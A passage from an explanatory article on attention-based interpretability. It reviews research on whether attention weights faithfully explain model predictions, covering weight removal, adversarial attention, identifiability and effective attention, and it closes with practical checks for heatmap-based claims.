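where θ is the output layer's weight vector. Each word supplies one number, θ · h_t, and the prediction depends only on their weighted average. An output of 0.01 requires an average of about −4.6. If the numbers for "waste" and "was" are both close to −4.6, moving weight from one to the other changes almost nothing. This is plausible in a BiLSTM, because the vector at "was" also contains information from the rest of the review.

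This happens whenever the two vectors have similar components along the direction that the output layer uses, even if neither vector is short. The argument about short values therefore only partly explains these results.

### Removing the items with the largest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested the weaker claim that attention weights rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance, whatever words those inputs represent. Their models sorted reviews and Yahoo questions into five or ten classes. Serrano and Smith removed inputs by masking them at the last attention layer.

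Removing the item with the largest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one. But the difference in effect was often tiny, even when the two weights differed by 0.4. In the vast majority of texts, removing the top item did not change the predicted class.

They then removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the class changed. Ranking by attention weight usually beat a random order but did worse than ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In all 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did.

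This result fits the value argument. As we saw for BERT, the gradient with respect to a weight is the dot product of the token's vector with the direction that affects the decision. Ranking by gradient therefore ranks tokens by their values, and it worked better than ranking by weights. Multiplying the gradient by the weight gives the token's contribution along that direction, and ranking by this product often needed slightly fewer removals than ranking by gradient alone.

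The results also depended heavily on the encoder. Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large share of the items to change the predicted class in models with recurrent encoders, but far fewer in models without an encoder. In the models without an encoder, attention weights also did about as well as gradients or better. They concluded that recurrent encoders spread the evidence from a few words over many positions. Self-attention layers can do the same in a transformer.

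### The reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's finding of weak correlations but not their argument from altered weights. They pointed out that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. They also argued that attention scores offer "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding another explanation does not make the first one false.

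"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests, using BiLSTM classifiers on yes-or-no classification datasets. The simplest test replaces the learned attention weights with equal ones during training. F1, a measure of accuracy, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes dataset but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles. Where equal weights do just as well, altering the learned weights cannot tell us much about whether attention explains the model's predictions.

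Another test measured how much attention weights normally vary when the same model is trained from eight random starting points. The weights varied little on short film-review sentences but a lot for patients without diabetes, so the altered weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients are less surprising.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained complete models to match the original model's predictions while using different attention weights. These adversarial models succeeded, though they had less freedom to vary the weights than Jain and Wallace, who altered them separately for each text. On long film reviews, one adversarial model had clearly different weights and reached an F1 of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original.

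For the last test, they gave fixed weights to a much simpler network that processes each word without its context. This table gives its F1 with weights from different sources:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
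| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights are not arbitrary, since they help a separate, simple network more than the weights it learns for itself. But the test measures which words are useful to the simple network, not which words the BiLSTM used. The adversary predicts as well as the original, yet on both sets of reviews its weights are worse for the simple network than equal weights. A model's weights can therefore be a poor guide to informative words even when its predictions are good.

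Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention weights explain a model's prediction depends on whether we want a plausible explanation or a faithful one. They thought that their results and those of Jain and Wallace did not rule out using attention for plausible explanations, but should make anyone looking for a single faithful account more cautious.

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, found that the goal of attention-based explanations is often to learn which input tokens matter most for a prediction, and that the implied user is a model developer. They argued that there is no compelling reason to use attention for that purpose, because saliency methods such as gradients are designed to measure the relevance of inputs.

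This is good advice, but researchers still have to choose among methods that disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements.

The numbers from 2019 do not apply directly to today's language models. The experiments mostly used recurrent classifiers with one attention layer before the output, or two in some of Serrano and Smith's models. These classifiers have no separate output matrix for each head and no residual stream that bypasses attention. They are an easier case in one respect, because the last attention layer feeds almost directly into the prediction. In a transformer, many more layers separate the middle attention weights from the prediction.

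### Different weights, same output

Jain and Wallace had to search for alternative weights. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that in a transformer head they generally exist whenever the text is long enough. Take one head and one query position with n source tokens. Let a be the row of n attention weights and T the table whose rows are the n projected values, so that the head's output is aT. Adding a row of changes δ to the weights keeps the output the same and the sum of the weights at 1 if

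δT = 0 and Σ_j δ_j = 0

The head computes T from value vectors with d_h entries, so the rank of T is at most d_h. The first condition therefore gives at most d_h independent equations, and the second adds one more. Since δ has n entries, it can still vary in at least n − d_h − 1 independent directions. For 128 tokens and a head of width 64, that is at least 63 directions. The softmax gives every available token a positive weight, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps all of those weights positive.

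The proof gives little information about how far the weights can move. Each step must stop when a weight reaches zero, so very small weights can leave little room for change. If one token has nearly all of the weight, an alternative exists only if some mixture of the other tokens' projected values equals that token's projected value.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, also object that the head must be able to produce the alternative weights from its queries and keys, and that the limited width of these vectors rules out some tables of weights. They conclude that weights are more identifiable than the earlier proof implied, but still not unique.

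Head 1 of the worked example has three tokens and width 1, so its attention weights can vary along one direction without changing the head's output of 0.475. For every 1 unit that A's weight rises, B's rises by 18 and C's falls by 19. As B's weight rises from 0 to 0.197, C's falls from 0.208 to 0, and A's rises only from 0.792 to 0.803.

Weight can shift between B and C because their values, 2 and 1.9, are nearly the same. A's value is very different, so the output almost determines A's weight. Yet A's weight overstates its token's contribution the most. Value length and identifiability are therefore separate problems. Using contribution vectors instead of weights corrects the overstatement but does not make the contributions unique, since B's could be anything from 0 to 0.395 without changing the output.

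Software can save the attention weights that a head computes, so nobody has to infer them from its output. This weakens the objection that different weights can produce the same output. But later layers receive only the head's output, so their calculations cannot depend on how B and C shared the weight.

### Effective attention in the worked example

As a remedy, Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention, the correction that lowered the scores for [SEP] in BERT. It is the row of numbers with the smallest length that gives the same output, and these numbers need not be positive or sum to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) uses a version that does keep the sum at 1. Applying both to head 1 gives:

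| Score in head 1 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.800 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| Contribution | 0.080 | 0.300 | 0.095 |
| Effective attention | 0.006 | 0.125 | 0.118 |
| Effective attention with a sum of 1 | 0.796 | 0.083 | 0.121 |

The original version removes nearly all of A's weight, while the version that requires a sum of 1 keeps almost all of it. That requirement makes the score independent of the zero point for the values, so A's value being close to zero no longer matters. Although B has three times C's weight and a slightly longer value, the original version puts B only slightly ahead of C, and the other puts C ahead. Both versions calculate the smallest numbers that would reproduce the output, rather than what each token supplied.

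On real models, effective attention removes some misleading patterns. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* sorted the attention tables of fine-tuned BERT models by their visual pattern. When effective attention replaced ordinary attention, the share of tables with vertical stripes, which mostly come from separators and other markers, fell on all five tasks, including from 31.8 to 13.0 percent on recognising paraphrases. But the program that sorted the tables was trained on ordinary attention tables labelled by people. It may have been less reliable on effective attention, which can contain negative numbers.

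### Claims that the weights can support

Attention weights record which positions a head attends to, so they can support claims about its general tendencies, such as Clark and colleagues' finding that one BERT head links direct objects to their verbs. Supporting such a claim requires many texts and a comparison with a simple rule, and it does not show that the head affected a particular prediction.

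Weights also give exact relative contributions when we read down a column of a heatmap, which shows the weight on one source token at different query positions. Within one head, and without an output gate, that token's projected value is the same at every query position. If "cat" has a weight of 0.6 at "slept" and 0.2 at a later word, the head adds three times as much of the same vector at "slept" as at the later word.

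When a head's output-value circuit is known, its attention weights can support a claim about mechanism, because they show which positions the head takes information from and the circuit shows how it uses that information. Suppose that a head copies, and that each unit of weight on a city's name raises the score of that name as the next token by about 3. If the last position puts 0.7 of its weight on "Paris" and 0.1 on "Rome", the head directly adds about 2.1 to the score for "Paris" and 0.3 to that for "Rome". Elhage and colleagues could interpret one-layer models in roughly this way because they had examined the circuits first.

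This still describes only one head's direct effect. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews how researchers moved from looking at attention patterns to removing whole heads and measuring the damage. Kadem and Zheng consider heatmaps useful for forming hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by intervening in the model. They also point out that such tests are weak when two heads do the same job, because removing either one may have little effect even though removing both does serious harm.

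### Averaged weights in recent language models

Recent studies of language models often average attention weights over many heads, which can hide important differences. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why models sometimes produce a word after an instruction not to use it. On the prompts where the forbidden word was hardest to suppress, attention to that word in the instruction averaged 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. Attention to "Do not" averaged 0.006 in both cases. The paper concludes that attention does not separate failures from successes and calls the weights a "routing signal", not a direct measure of the information a model uses.

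The averages can't rule out a difference in a few heads. In a model with 144 heads, such as the smallest GPT-2, a single head that puts all of its weight on one token raises that token's average by only 0.007. One head can therefore attend strongly to a token and retrieve information from it with almost no trace in an averaged heatmap. The weight can also fall on a word other than the information's original source if an earlier layer has already moved the information, as in the Claude Haiku example where "a" contained information about Zambia.

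Dangal and Shakya found that how steeply a model's average attention fell with distance did not predict how well it retrieved facts. Average attention at 80 tokens was 92 percent lower than at 5 tokens in GPT-2, 90 percent lower in Llama-3.2-1B and 82 percent lower in OPT-1.3B. To test retrieval, they gave models texts with four similar facts about invented names and checked whether the correct name ranked above the other three.

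They also changed the weights directly by adding up to 2.0 to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head and layer. Adding 2.0 raised the average attention to these tokens by 16 to 24 percent at a distance of five tokens. The change had no effect on the predictions of GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B, and its mixed effects on OPT-1.3B roughly cancelled out.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens help because of what their vectors contain, not how much attention they receive. Their evidence is limited. They did not confirm that attention also rose at distances of 40 to 90 tokens, where they report no effect, and they ran the Llama models with only two random seeds. The rise in attention is also small for a change that multiplies a token's exponentiated score by 7.4. Even a large rise might have had little effect, because raising a token's score changes the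 head's output in proportion to α_ij (f(x_j) − z), which is close to zero when the token's value f(x_j) is close to the output z.

### Checks for a claim based on a heatmap

The checks depend on the claim. If the claim is only that a head selects a certain kind of token, the weights are the right evidence, but the pattern should hold on new texts, including ones chosen to break it. Luger and colleagues ran such a test and found that their year-joining head did not follow its apparent rule for every year.

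A claim that certain words led to a prediction should pass more checks:

- Name the layer, heads and query position, and say how many others would have given a different picture. If the heatmap averages over heads, look at the heads separately.
- Replace the weights with equal ones. If the prediction hardly changes, the pattern of weights cannot explain it. In a trained transformer this can create unusual vectors, so a large change is weaker evidence than no change.
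- Calculate the contribution vectors of the highlighted tokens and say where the value bias is counted. Measure them along a direction that matters for the answer, such as the difference between two possible next words.
- Look for tokens with nearly the same projected value as the highlighted one. The output gives no reason to credit one of them over another.
- Change the highlighted word in the input and run the whole model again. This tests whether the word matters, which a change at its position in a later layer does not.
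- Compare the effect with that of changing the same number of random words and of words with small weights. Report whether the test zeroed, masked, deleted or replaced them, since the results can differ.
- If removing a head or word has no effect, remove likely substitutes along with it before calling it unimportant.
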